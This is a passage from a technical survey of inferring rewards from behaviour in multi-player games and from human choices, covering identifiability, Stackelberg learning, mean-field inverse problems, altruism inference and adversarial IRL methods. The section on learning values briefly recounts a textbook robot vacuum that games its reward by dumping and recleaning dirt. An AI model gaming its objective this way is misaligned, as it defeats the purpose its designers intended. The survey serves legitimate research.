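In a simulation with one rival and 2,000 markets, Liu and Lin reduced η from 0.4 to 0.02. The confidence interval for a payoff that did not depend on the rival stayed about 0.11 wide. The interval for a payoff that did depend on the rival widened from 0.3 to 8.8, although the payoffs remained formally identifiable throughout.

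Liu and Lin then examined US airline data from 2016 to 2019 to see what American Airlines' choice of routes shows about how much Southwest's presence on a route matters to it. The data cover 241 routes between large cities, with 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. To obtain different rival policies, they divided the data into six groups by period and distance.

Southwest was active in 95.4% of cases, so its behaviour varied little. In principle, the data determine 42 of the 48 dimensions of American's payoffs, including some that involve Southwest. But even the best-measured of these had a 95% confidence interval 52.7 logits wide. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of an action, and American's observed choices span only 8.9 logits, about the distance between probabilities of 1.2% and 98.8%. The interval therefore rules out very little, and a payoff that does not depend on Southwest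 also fits the data acceptably.

By a rough calculation, shrinking the interval to 8.9 would take 35 times as much independent data. That estimate may be too low, because in three of the five ways Liu and Lin divided the data, Southwest's behaviour differed between groups no more than chance would produce. The groups also contain different kinds of route, so some of the apparent differences in policy may be differences between routes, which don't help identify American's payoffs.

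### Choosing what to observe

Unlike an observer of airlines, who has to wait for Southwest to change its policy, a participant in a game can change its own. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault and colleagues study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds to it. They measure the leader's loss relative to the policy it would choose if it knew the follower's reward. This measure differs from the Nash gap, which assumes that the other player does not react to a deviation.

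A small version of their ranger example shows what can go wrong. Rangers patrol site A with probability p and site B otherwise. Poachers value A over B by v and lose f if they choose the patrolled site, so they prefer A to B by

v − f(2p − 1).

Suppose that the rangers have always divided their time equally, and noisy poachers with λ = 1 choose A 73% of the time. This gives v = 1 but does not determine f, the poachers' fear of patrols. The table shows how many poachers the rangers would catch with the best plan for each of two guesses about f, assuming they catch everyone who chooses the patrolled site.

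| Rangers' plan | Caught if f is really 0 | Caught if f is really 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume f = 0: always patrol A | 73% | 2% |
| Assume f = 5: patrol A 55% of the time | 52% | 51% |

Both guesses perfectly fit the poachers' choices over years of equal patrols. Any other fixed patrol would also give only one equation for two unknowns. But if the rangers patrol A 80% of the time for a while, poachers with f = 0 will still choose A 73% of the time, while those with f = 5 will choose it only 12% of the time.

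Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games, no fixed leader policy reveals enough to avoid such losses, however long the learner watches. They constructed such a game for any level of follower noise. To avoid the losses, the learner needs to know only the parts of the reward that affect which leader policy is best.

Their own algorithm chooses the policies to try. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the leader knows how noisy the follower is. After a warm-up with a planned mixture of policies, each round proceeds as follows:

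1. Estimate the weights that make the follower's past responses most likely.
2. Choose the leader policy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most.
3. Observe one response and add it to the data.

A less extreme policy can be more informative than the most extreme one. In the ranger example, the information that one response gives about f is proportional to (2p − 1)²q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a poacher chooses A. If f is 5, this expression is 0.038 when the rangers patrol A 80% of the time but only 0.018 when they always patrol A, because nearly every poacher then goes to B and the responses hardly vary.

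This calculation uses an estimate of the reward that the leader is trying to learn, so the algorithm needs a warm-up. In theory, the warm-up's length grows exponentially with the ratio of the follower's reward to its noise, because when this ratio is high, the follower almost never takes the actions it likes less. In practice, the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

After K further rounds, the leader's loss is at most of order

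d/√K,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on the factor 1/√K in general, since there are games in which every method, however it chooses its policies, loses on the order of √(d/K) on average.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated anti-poaching task from GUARD, a collection of realistic security games. They compared it with a leader who tried a random policy in every round, one who kept a single random policy, and three methods that learned from experts already playing an equilibrium. Over 50 repetitions, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat all of them. The equilibrium methods had an advantage that real rangers would lack, because the experimenters had to know the equilibrium to generate the expert data.

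The bound applies to the leader's final policy and does not count losses during the trial patrols. It also assumes that poachers respond to each patrol as if it were the only one. Poachers who realised they were part of an experiment might behave misleadingly. The method covers games with a single move, and extending it to games with states is an open problem.

### Rearranging a whole population

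A separate branch of mathematics asks what an observer could learn about a mean-field game by starting the population in every possible way. It describes players who move continuously through space, with two equations:

−∂u/∂t − Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m), with u(x, T) = G(x, m(x, T)),

∂m/∂t − Δm − div(m∇u) = 0, with m(x, 0) = m₀(x).

Here m(x, t) is the density of players at position x and time t, and u(x, t) is the lowest expected cost for a player at x from time t until the end. The running cost F depends on the player's position and how crowded that position is, and G is the final cost. Each player moves in the direction in which u falls fastest, with random disturbances. The equation for u runs backwards in time from the final cost, and the equation for m runs forwards from the starting distribution m₀.

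Liu, Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, suppose the observer knows the total expected cost u(x, 0) from every position x, for every starting distribution m₀. They prove that these data determine F and G completely if F does not change over time, both functions are smooth enough to equal their power series in the density, and both are zero where nobody is present.

The proof starts from a nearly empty space, with density εf(x) for a tiny ε, so the players hardly affect each other and spread out at random. The total cost then changes in proportion to ε, by an amount that depends only on the first coefficients in the power series of F and G. Varying the shape f reveals these coefficients at every position. Combining two small populations reveals the second coefficients, and the later ones follow in the same way until both functions are known.

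Requiring zero cost in empty places is a strong condition, because it rules out places that are better than others even without a crowd, such as an empty road that is faster than its neighbour. But some such condition is necessary. Liu and colleagues give two different running costs that don't depend on the crowd and whose expected total is zero from every starting position. Both vary over time, so a positive cost at one time can cancel a negative cost at another.

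Liu and Zhang (2022), in *On an Inverse Boundary Problem for Mean Field Games*, call the nearly empty population physically unrealistic and start instead with a full population spread evenly over the space. Their observer watches only one region of the space, seeing the costs u inside it at the start, the density m inside it at the end, and both along its border throughout. For a given final cost, these data determine F inside the region if the observer again has them for every starting distribution. The running cost must now be zero at the even density and increase with crowding.

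Ordinary demonstrations don't provide the data these theorems need. GPS records show where drivers went from the places where they happened to start, but not the total cost of each trip in the same units as the reward. To get that data, a city would have to arrange its traffic in every possible way and, each time, learn the expected cost from every starting point.

If an observer also knew the costs on the two roads, the quiet Sunday would be informative. When traffic on road 1 falls from 60% to 35% of the usual total, the reward on that road rises by 0.25c. An observer who sees it rise by 0.125 can conclude that c is 0.5, but could not work this out from the routes alone. The theorems are therefore strong because they use cost data as well as varied starting distributions. More recent work needs less variety. Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, a book with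 the same title as the 2022 paper, include stability results based on a single measurement. They describe the whole field as still in its infancy.

### Separating altruism from preference

No toll can separate altruism from crowding on the two roads, because behaviour depends only on the product (1 + κ)c, where κ is the weight that drivers give to the delay they cause others. A charge that depends on crowding can. Suppose that tolls have shown that (1 + κ)c = 1 and b₁ − b₂ = 0.2. The city now charges each driver an amount equal to the share of drivers on the same road. If altruistic drivers care about other people's charges as much as about their delays, the new equilibrium satisfies

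(1 + κ)(c + 1)(2x − 1) = 0.2.

Selfish drivers with c = 1 would put 55% of traffic on road 1, and fully altruistic drivers with c = 0.5 would put 53.3% there. The city knows the size of the charge, so any extra reaction to it must come from altruism.

The regulator in the fishery model of Cao and colleagues also knows the charge it imposes, so it needs no second experiment. In their simulation, the regulator recovered both altruism and the players' cost of effort with an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimates from real players would not be this precise. The simulated players followed the assumed linear rule exactly, so there was no noise in the regression on their actions.

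In small groups, an observer can change who is present. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that player i in a group of n acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + κᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum runs over the other players. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the player wants for itself. The altruism level κᵢ is zero for a selfish player and negative for one who wants the others to do badly.

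A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague who enjoys making soup may like passing onions or may want to help. If the cook stops when paired with someone who does not care about soup, the cook probably wanted to help.

Changing the group also changes how the other players act, which changes where the cook's own actions lead. This works like a second set of transition probabilities and can remove the shaping ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every player appears in two groups where the effects of their actions differ enough, noisy equilibrium play determines all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra player can be enough. For example, if three cooks work in pairs, each cook appears in two groups.

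The test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One chef's goal was to deliver dishes, another's was to cook, and the third's was to do both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile to their colleagues. The learner saw 1,000 recordings, either all of one pair of chefs or divided among the three possible pairs. An AI partner then replaced one chef and used the inferred rewards to act with various levels of altruism towards the other. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1.

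| Recordings | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| One pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |

The last column compares the chef's earnings with what the chef would earn beside a partner who knew the true rewards. With recordings of all three pairs, the AI could be as helpful as such a partner, even though no chef in the recordings had been helpful. A competing method that learned from one pair was much less reliable. As its intended altruism increased, its partner's earnings did not improve and sometimes fell, so an AI that confuses what people want with how they feel about their colleagues can do harm by trying to help.

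Adding groups helped some methods more than others. In randomly generated three-player games, the error in altruism for the method used in the kitchen fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with four. Another of Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods, which computes full equilibria for each candidate reward, had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four groups. But it was less robust in games with four players, and too slow for the kitchen.

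The theory assumes that each player knows what their colleagues want and is equally altruistic towards everyone. A chef who helps friends but not strangers violates the second assumption. Changing that chef's partner would also change the altruism level the observer is trying to measure.

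## Algorithms that infer rewards in games

Most working algorithms learn from one set of recordings, without a second toll, partner or starting population. Many rewards fit those recordings, but the algorithms return only one. Which one they return depends either on an explicit rule, such as preferring the most random behaviour that matches the data, or simply on where the optimisation stops.

Researchers test these algorithms by checking how closely the resulting policies reproduce the recorded behaviour, how well the inferred reward correlates with the true one, or how well the reward works after something changes. Copying can also reproduce the recorded behaviour, so only the last two tests can show an advantage over it.

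### One classifier per player

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended GAIL to Markov games. In their method, MA-GAIL, each player i has its own classifier Dᵢ(s, aᵢ) to tell expert i from the learner. The classifiers maximise

Σᵢ ( E[ log Dᵢ(s, aᵢ) ] under the experts + E[ log(1 − Dᵢ(s, aᵢ)) ] under the learners ),

while reinforcement learning adjusts the policies to minimise it. A designer who knows that the players cooperate can give them one shared reward, and a designer who knows that the game is zero-sum can give them opposite ones.

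The theory assumes that the experts play a Nash equilibrium, that each expert's policy is the only best response to the others, and that every inferred reward leads to a single solution. It compares each learner with its expert in a game where all the other players are experts. But a learner that has only recordings cannot play alongside the experts, so the practical algorithm has the learners play together and compares their play with the recordings. As Tang and colleagues showed with their examples, learners can match the experts perfectly in this comparison and still have a large Nash gap.

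Song and colleagues used 100 to 400 recorded games of 50 steps each. In one cooperative task, a listener must reach one of three landmarks, but only a speaker that cannot move knows which one. With a shared reward, MA-GAIL matched the experts after 200 recordings, while cloning still fell far short after 400. In a competitive task, one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to keep it away. Against a cloned adversary, a cloned player earned 24.2 and a player trained with separate classifiers earned 28.7. These scores measure how well the copies perform in the original game. They don't measure the Nash gap, because they don't include the best deviation against each copy.

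*Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020) points out that MA-GAIL's classifiers cannot serve as rewards after training because, as in GAIL, their outputs converge to 1/2.

### A classifier that leaves a reward behind

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by changing the form of the classifier. Their method, MA-AIRL, uses

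Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [ exp(fᵢ) + πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ],

where πᵢ is the learner's current policy, which the algorithm knows, and fᵢ is a function it has to learn. The policy's reward is log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ), which equals fᵢ − log πᵢ(aᵢ | s). When the learner matches the expert, Dᵢ is still 1/2, but fᵢ must then equal log πᵢ(aᵢ | s). For a noisy expert with λ = 1, this logarithm is Q − V, so fᵢ shows how much better one action is than another.

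On its own, fᵢ is no more useful than a copy of the policy, because anyone who has the copy can take its logarithm. MA-AIRL therefore splits it, as the single-agent version does, into a reward gᵢ and a shaping term:

fᵢ = gᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s).

The guarantee for this split requires a reward that depends only on the state. Here gᵢ also depends on the player's action, so the guarantee does not apply.

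MA-AIRL also assumes an unusual equilibrium, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. It comes from a hypothetical process in which players take turns revising their actions. Each player sees the others' current actions and picks a new action with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ). The equilibrium is the fixed distribution that the joint actions settle into if this process continues forever.

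In the stag hunt, where both hunters have the same payoffs, each joint action then has probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff. Both hunt stag 81% of the time, both hunt hare 11%, and they choose differently 8%. If they each chose stag just as often but independently, they would choose differently 25% of the time. Players who move simultaneously without communicating cannot coordinate as well as the theory assumes. The policies that Yu and colleagues trained choose each player's action separately, so the theory describes them only approximately.

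The probability of a joint action has no simple formula in this equilibrium. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of the probabilities of each player's action given the others' actions. They prove that maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same reward parameters as maximising the true likelihood when there are many recordings, provided that the game has only one equilibrium of this type and the experts play it.

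In one test of MA-AIRL with 200 recorded games, three players had to cover three landmarks. The experts scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random play −391.3. Both methods thus closed at least 97% of the gap between random and expert play, and MA-AIRL copied the experts only slightly better than MA-GAIL.

The difference was larger for the rewards. In the keep-away task, the inferred rewards had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. In the landmark task, the correlation stayed high for MA-AIRL, but for MA-GAIL it started high and fell sharply during training, as expected if its classifiers gradually lose their information.

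The correlation between two rewards in the original game can be misleadingly low or high. On the route of the taxi that shuttles between the station and the airport, the true reward runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and its shaped version runs 0.9, 0, 0.9, 0. Their correlation is −1, although they lead to the same policy there. Two rewards that differ only by a term that vanishes at the observed population have a correlation of 1 there, but can disagree completely after a toll is introduced. Yu and colleagues did not test their rewards in a changed environment.

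### Fixing the population

MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL become impractical with hundreds of players. The individual-level method of Chen and colleagues, mean-field IRL, needs only the population distribution. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the distribution at each time step from the share of recorded players in each state.
2. Hold this distribution fixed, so that each player faces an ordinary one-agent problem.
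3. For the current reward parameters ω, compute a best response by working backwards from the last time step.
4. Calculate L(ω), the average reward of the recorded players minus the value of the best response, with both measured by the current reward.
5. Change ω to increase L(ω), and return to step 3.

With an exact best response, L(ω) is never positive, and it is zero when the recorded behaviour is a best response. A constant reward also makes L(ω) zero, so this goal does not determine which reward to choose.

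A best response can jump from one action to another when the reward changes slightly, which makes gradients useless. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate it with a smoother policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ).

A game with one step and two actions shows the effect. Suppose that the experts always take the first action, and let d be its learned advantage over the second. The smooth policy takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), so the objective becomes

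L = d / (1 + exp(βd)),

which is largest at d = 1.28/β. Chen and colleagues set β = 1 in their experiments. If training runs to the end, the method will then learn an advantage of 1.28 in this game, whether the experts' true advantage is 0.1 or 10. A larger β brings the smooth policy closer to a best response but shrinks the learned advantage towards zero. The ranking of the two actions is right in every case, but the size of the difference comes from the algorithm.

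### The most random behaviour that fits

In 2023, Chen and co-authors published an adversarial version of mean-field IRL. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, explain that this method assumes noisy experts in an entropy-regularised equilibrium. Against a fixed population, each candidate reward then implies exactly one policy, so the learner can search for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely. The method covers only games with a fixed number of steps.

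Anahtarci and colleagues' method is for games that never end and whose population distribution, ρᴱ, stays constant. It assumes that the experts play an exact equilibrium. Like the later method of Alkır and colleagues, it selects the most random policy that keeps ρᴱ constant and matches the experts' average features. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, this policy is also an equilibrium of the real game, because it gets as much reward against ρᴱ as the experts do, which is the most any policy can get, and the population distribution stays the same when everyone follows it.

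This guarantee is about copying, since it holds whatever the reward weights are. The learner also obtains weights as a by-product. Each constraint in the optimisation has a multiplier that measures how strongly it binds, and the multipliers on the features serve as reward weights. The constraints that hold the population constant also have multipliers, which act like an extra reward for being in each state. The selected policy is a noisy best response to the features and these extra rewards together. There is no reason to think the extra rewards are part of what the players want, or that they would stay the same in a new environment.

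The problem is not convex when solved for the policy, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Anahtarci and colleagues make it convex by rewriting it in terms of the occupancy measure, and prove that gradient descent then converges at a guaranteed rate.

In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) replace the fixed list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The reward becomes a weighted sum of similarities to reference situations, so it can take many more shapes. They prove that gradient ascent on the likelihood approaches a point where the gradient is zero. They also tested the method in a traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse between states. Its error in reproducing the experts' policy was less than a tenth of that of a linear reward with about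 as many parameters.

Alkır and colleagues extended both kinds of reward to players who care about their long-run average reward. With a discount factor γ, errors in the estimated values shrink by a factor of γ at each step of the computation, which guarantees convergence. Long-run averages have no discount factor, so for kernel rewards Alkır and colleagues assume that some states have at least a minimum probability of coming next, whatever the players do. Subtracting this common part leaves transition probabilities that add up to a number κ below 1, and errors then shrink by a factor of κ at each step.

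One test is a game about malware. Each player's computer has a severity level from 0 to 0.9. Repairing it resets the level to 0, and doing nothing moves it at random to the same or a higher level. The experts repair at 0.5 and above. The recovered policy was close to the experts', with the largest error at severity 0.5, where it repaired 86% of the time instead of always.

However, a learner in this game can find the policy without a reward, using only the population distribution and the transition probabilities, which the method takes as known. In the experts' population, the share of computers at severity 0.5 equals the share at 0.4. Unrepaired computers from lower levels arrive at both in equal numbers, so the shares can be equal only if the experts repair every computer at 0.5. The same reasoning gives the policy at every other level.

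As on the two roads, the test cannot separate the reward weights. The true reward penalizes each player by 0.1 times their own severity, plus their severity times the population's average severity. That average is constant at 0.317, so the data determine only the total penalty of 0.417 per unit of severity.

The kernel does not help with this. In a second test, where customers choose between two service providers, Alkır and colleagues placed all the kernel's reference situations at the experts' population. The recovered population differed from the true one by less than 0.01 in total, but this difference again measures only the fit.

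### Is it circular to fix the population?

All these methods for large populations estimate the distribution from samples and then look for behaviour that is optimal against the estimate. One could object that this is circular, because the distribution results from the behaviour the learner is trying to explain.

The objection has a good answer when the goal is to explain recordings, because the experts did respond to that population, which makes it part of the data. Anahtarci and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that letting the method choose the distribution would be worse. It could find a different population with the same average features, and the policy might not be optimal against either that population or the real one.

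Sampling error is a more serious problem. In the two-road example, an estimate of the 60% share from a sample of 100 drivers is typically off by about five percentage points. Even if the observer knows c, the inferred advantage of road 1 can be 0.1c or 0.3c instead of 0.2c. The 2024 paper argues that using an estimated population leads to an approximate equilibrium, and omits the error analysis as straightforward. The 2025 paper calls a formal analysis of finite samples an important direction for future work.

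The malware game suggests that estimating the distribution from a sample complicates the analysis. Computers reach severity 0.1 only if their owners did nothing at 0 or 0.1, so no policy can keep the share at 0.1 above 11.25% of the share at 0. The experts never repair at these levels, so the true shares are exactly at this limit. In a large random sample, the estimated share at 0.1 will exceed the limit about half the time, and then no policy can keep the estimated distribution constant. Alkır and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their algorithm the exact distribution.

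The circularity becomes real when everyone adopts the learned policy, because its errors then shift the population, as a copy's errors do.

### Learning from recordings alone

Scientists who study animals usually have no simulator for running the trial policies that adversarial methods need, and they cannot make the animals repeat their interactions. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only a fixed set of recordings and does not need the transition probabilities. It works with continuous states and either discrete or continuous actions.

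The method assumes that a player's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, as a weighted sum of features:

rᵢ(s′) = wᵢ · Φ(s′).

A neural network learns the features Φ, which all players share, but each player has its own weights wᵢ. A second function, Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ), predicts the discounted total of the features that will follow an action, averaged over what the other players usually do. The long-term value of the action is wᵢ · Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ).

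Training combines two goals. One is that the action a player actually took should have a higher value than randomly sampled alternatives. This avoids having to add up the probabilities of infinitely many continuous actions. The other is that the predictions should agree from one recorded step to the next:

Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≈ Φ(s′) + γΨᵢ(s′, aᵢ′).

Without this second condition, Ψᵢ could be any function that ranks the actions correctly, and its weights would not describe a reward.

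Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as "reward compatibility rather than reward identification". A compatible reward makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what the player expects others to do. Because the method averages over the other players' actions, it cannot distinguish the three stag hunters who all chose stag 88% of the time, and any of their payoffs would be compatible.

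In simulations with discrete actions, the method outperformed the competing methods. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. The correlation test can't be used here because nobody knows the animals' true rewards. The inferred rewards are hypotheses that neuroscientists could compare with recordings of brain activity, but they are not predictions of what the animals would do in a new enclosure.

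### What happens when something changes

Song and colleagues tested MA-GAIL on simulated two-legged walkers that carry a long plank together. The experts walked on flat ground with heavy weights, and the learners had to walk on bumpy ground with lighter ones. With ten recordings, clones failed 39.8% of the time and earned an average reward of 1.3, while MA-GAIL's walkers failed 26.2% of the time and earned 26.6.

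This comparison includes a copy of the old behaviour, but MA-GAIL had an advantage unrelated to inferring rewards. Its walkers practised on the bumpy ground while the classifiers compared them with the old recordings, and the clones never practised there. The result shows that practice in the new environment helps, but not that a reward already learned in one environment can be reused in another.

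Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that. They learned rewards from ten recorded runs of a population of 100 players, changed the transition probabilities, and computed new policies from the learned rewards. The table shows how much these policies earned under the true reward, compared with a policy computed from the true reward. The population-level method is the earlier method, which treats the population as a single cooperative agent.

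| Game | True reward | Individual-level inference | Population-level inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in quality | −35.05 | −35.54 | −35.92 |
| Malware | −18.06 | −18.52 | −19.15 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 94.27 | 93.58 | 93.21 |
| Virus (cooperative) | −1.17 | −1.61 | −1.55 |
| Left-right (cooperative) | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.55 |

Individual-level inference did better in the three games with selfish players, and population-level inference did slightly better in the two cooperative ones. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The policies differed more clearly, and in the investment and malware games, those from individual-level inference were more than three times closer to the correct policy, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

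Chen and colleagues did not run the old policy in the new environment, so their results cannot show whether inferring a reward was better than copying. In the investment game, for example, the average quality at which improving a product became harder rose from 4 to 5, and firms that kept following the old policy might have lost little.

Even for selfish players, Chen and colleagues compared social optima instead of equilibria, because a social optimum is more likely to be unique. This choice further weakens the evaluation in the investment game, where each firm loses 0.2 points for every unit of average quality in the market. A single firm cannot change the average, so the penalty does not affect what selfish firms do, and its size cannot be inferred from their behaviour. But the social optimum depends heavily on the penalty, so a good score in this game cannot mean that the method learned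 the penalty from the demonstrations.

In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen experiment, an AI partner used the inferred rewards to help a chef. The experiment changed one of the players instead of the transitions. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) changed how the players learn. It infers an unknown payment rule, such as a platform's bonuses, from the actions of players who are still learning to respond to it. The players in the model never reach an equilibrium, which is useful.

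In the model, players keep a running average of what each action would have earned against the others' recent actions, and they choose better actions more often. For example, a stag hunter with λ = 1 who responds only to the partner's last move chooses stag 95% of the time after the partner hunted stag and 27% after the partner hunted hare. The log odds are 3 and −1, which equal the payoff differences between stag and hare in the two cases. With a steady partner who randomises, the hunter's choices would reveal only an average of these differences. An and Du prove that responses of this kind determine all such payoff differences if the observer knows how noisy the players are and sees every combination of the others' actions.

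An and Du report two errors, one in the estimated payoff differences and one in predicting behaviour after a change in the players' learning rate, noise and amount of exploration. With four players and payments from a randomly generated neural network, their method did better on both measures than estimating a separate payoff for every joint action. When the payments followed a known formula, such as a congestion charge, fitting that formula worked best. Assuming the wrong noise level led to large prediction errors in every case. With 40 to 300 players, the payoff errors stayed very small, but the predictions became less accurate as the number of players grew.

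The payment rule stayed the same throughout these tests, so they do not cover a new toll or a closed road. All the methods compared also infer payoffs, so the tests again do not show how well a copy of the old behaviour would have done.

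## Inferring human preferences from human behaviour

Most of the experiments so far used simulated players, so the researchers knew what the players wanted and how they made decisions. An observer of real people knows neither. Some AI researchers still hope to learn people's values from their behaviour, so that AI systems can pursue those values instead of a goal that a programmer wrote.

### The case for learning values

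Written goals can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. The paper also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

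People often find it easier to show what they want than to specify it, as Abbeel and Ng observed about driving, but copying their behaviour is not always enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists three reasons to infer a reward instead: the system may have to outperform people, work in new environments, or be open to inspection. For example, a system that copies a mediocre chess player will play mediocre chess, while one that infers that the player is trying to win can look for better moves, including in positions the player never reached.

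### One behaviour, several explanations

Suppose a chess player loses a queen through carelessness. A learner that assumes perfect play will infer that the player wanted to lose it. To infer the right goal, the learner has to identify which moves were mistakes, but whether a move is a mistake depends on the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward fits π when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

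The taxi driver who always takes the left road from the station to the airport could be any of the following:

| Planner | Reward | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 at the airport | Wants to be at the airport and drives there |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 at the airport | Wants to avoid the airport and gets every decision wrong |
| Repeats a fixed policy | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and drives out of habit |

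An explanation like the second one exists for any planner p and reward R. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every environment. Watching the driver before and after the roadworks was enough to determine the reward when the observer knew how the driver chose. Without that knowledge, the observer can't rule out the second explanation by watching the driver on more road layouts. A system that accepted the second explanation and tried to help would keep the taxi away from the airport.

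Caution offers little protection if every reward function remains possible. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if two roads have unknown rewards between −1 and 1, a system that always chooses the same road could lose 2 relative to the better road. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1, which is the lowest any policy can achieve.

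### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple theories does not eliminate the second and third explanations, even though both look contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The habit explanation is that program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible. Describing the driver who gets everything wrong takes only two more minus signs than describing the driver who gets everything right, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

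The explanation we would accept is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it must include how far each decision falls short of the person's aims. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to include the strength of the bias for each product. We cannot settle such questions from the policy alone, since people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices between certain gambles were rational. The answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side.

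The results about short explanations hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the acceptable explanation is longer, and they support this with examples like these. Even if the conjecture is false, the learner still has to choose between R and −R.

### Assumptions and other evidence

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. A learner needs such assumptions too. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance rules out the driver who gets everything wrong, but it is not enough to identify which of a normal driver's choices are mistakes. In 2019,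 Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead, using demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help us infer their preferences when the decision alone is ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning pair. Her call fits both rewards, although they are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read Alice's decision procedure as a program, we could see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour,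 and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. This works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, which is hard to determine when the program is a human brain.

An observer could also ask Alice what she prefers, but her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assumptions about her honesty and self-knowledge. People's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

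Partial knowledge of biases is more practical. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner who knows which bias a person has can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Wrongly assuming that the person is noisily rational harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. One of their simulated people looks only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a small reward nearby without noticing a large one further away. Suppose the small reward is worth 1 and the large one, four steps further on, is worth 100. An observer who assumes full foresight and a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the large reward is worth at most 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5, whereas an observer who knows that the person is short-sighted will conclude nothing about its value.

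Mistakes about which options a person had can be just as misleading. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess the cheaper alternative. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two products will infer a taste for flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot's inference shifts towards the opposite reward.

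### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Since no model of human choice is exactly right, a designer needs to know which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model of how the person plans. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

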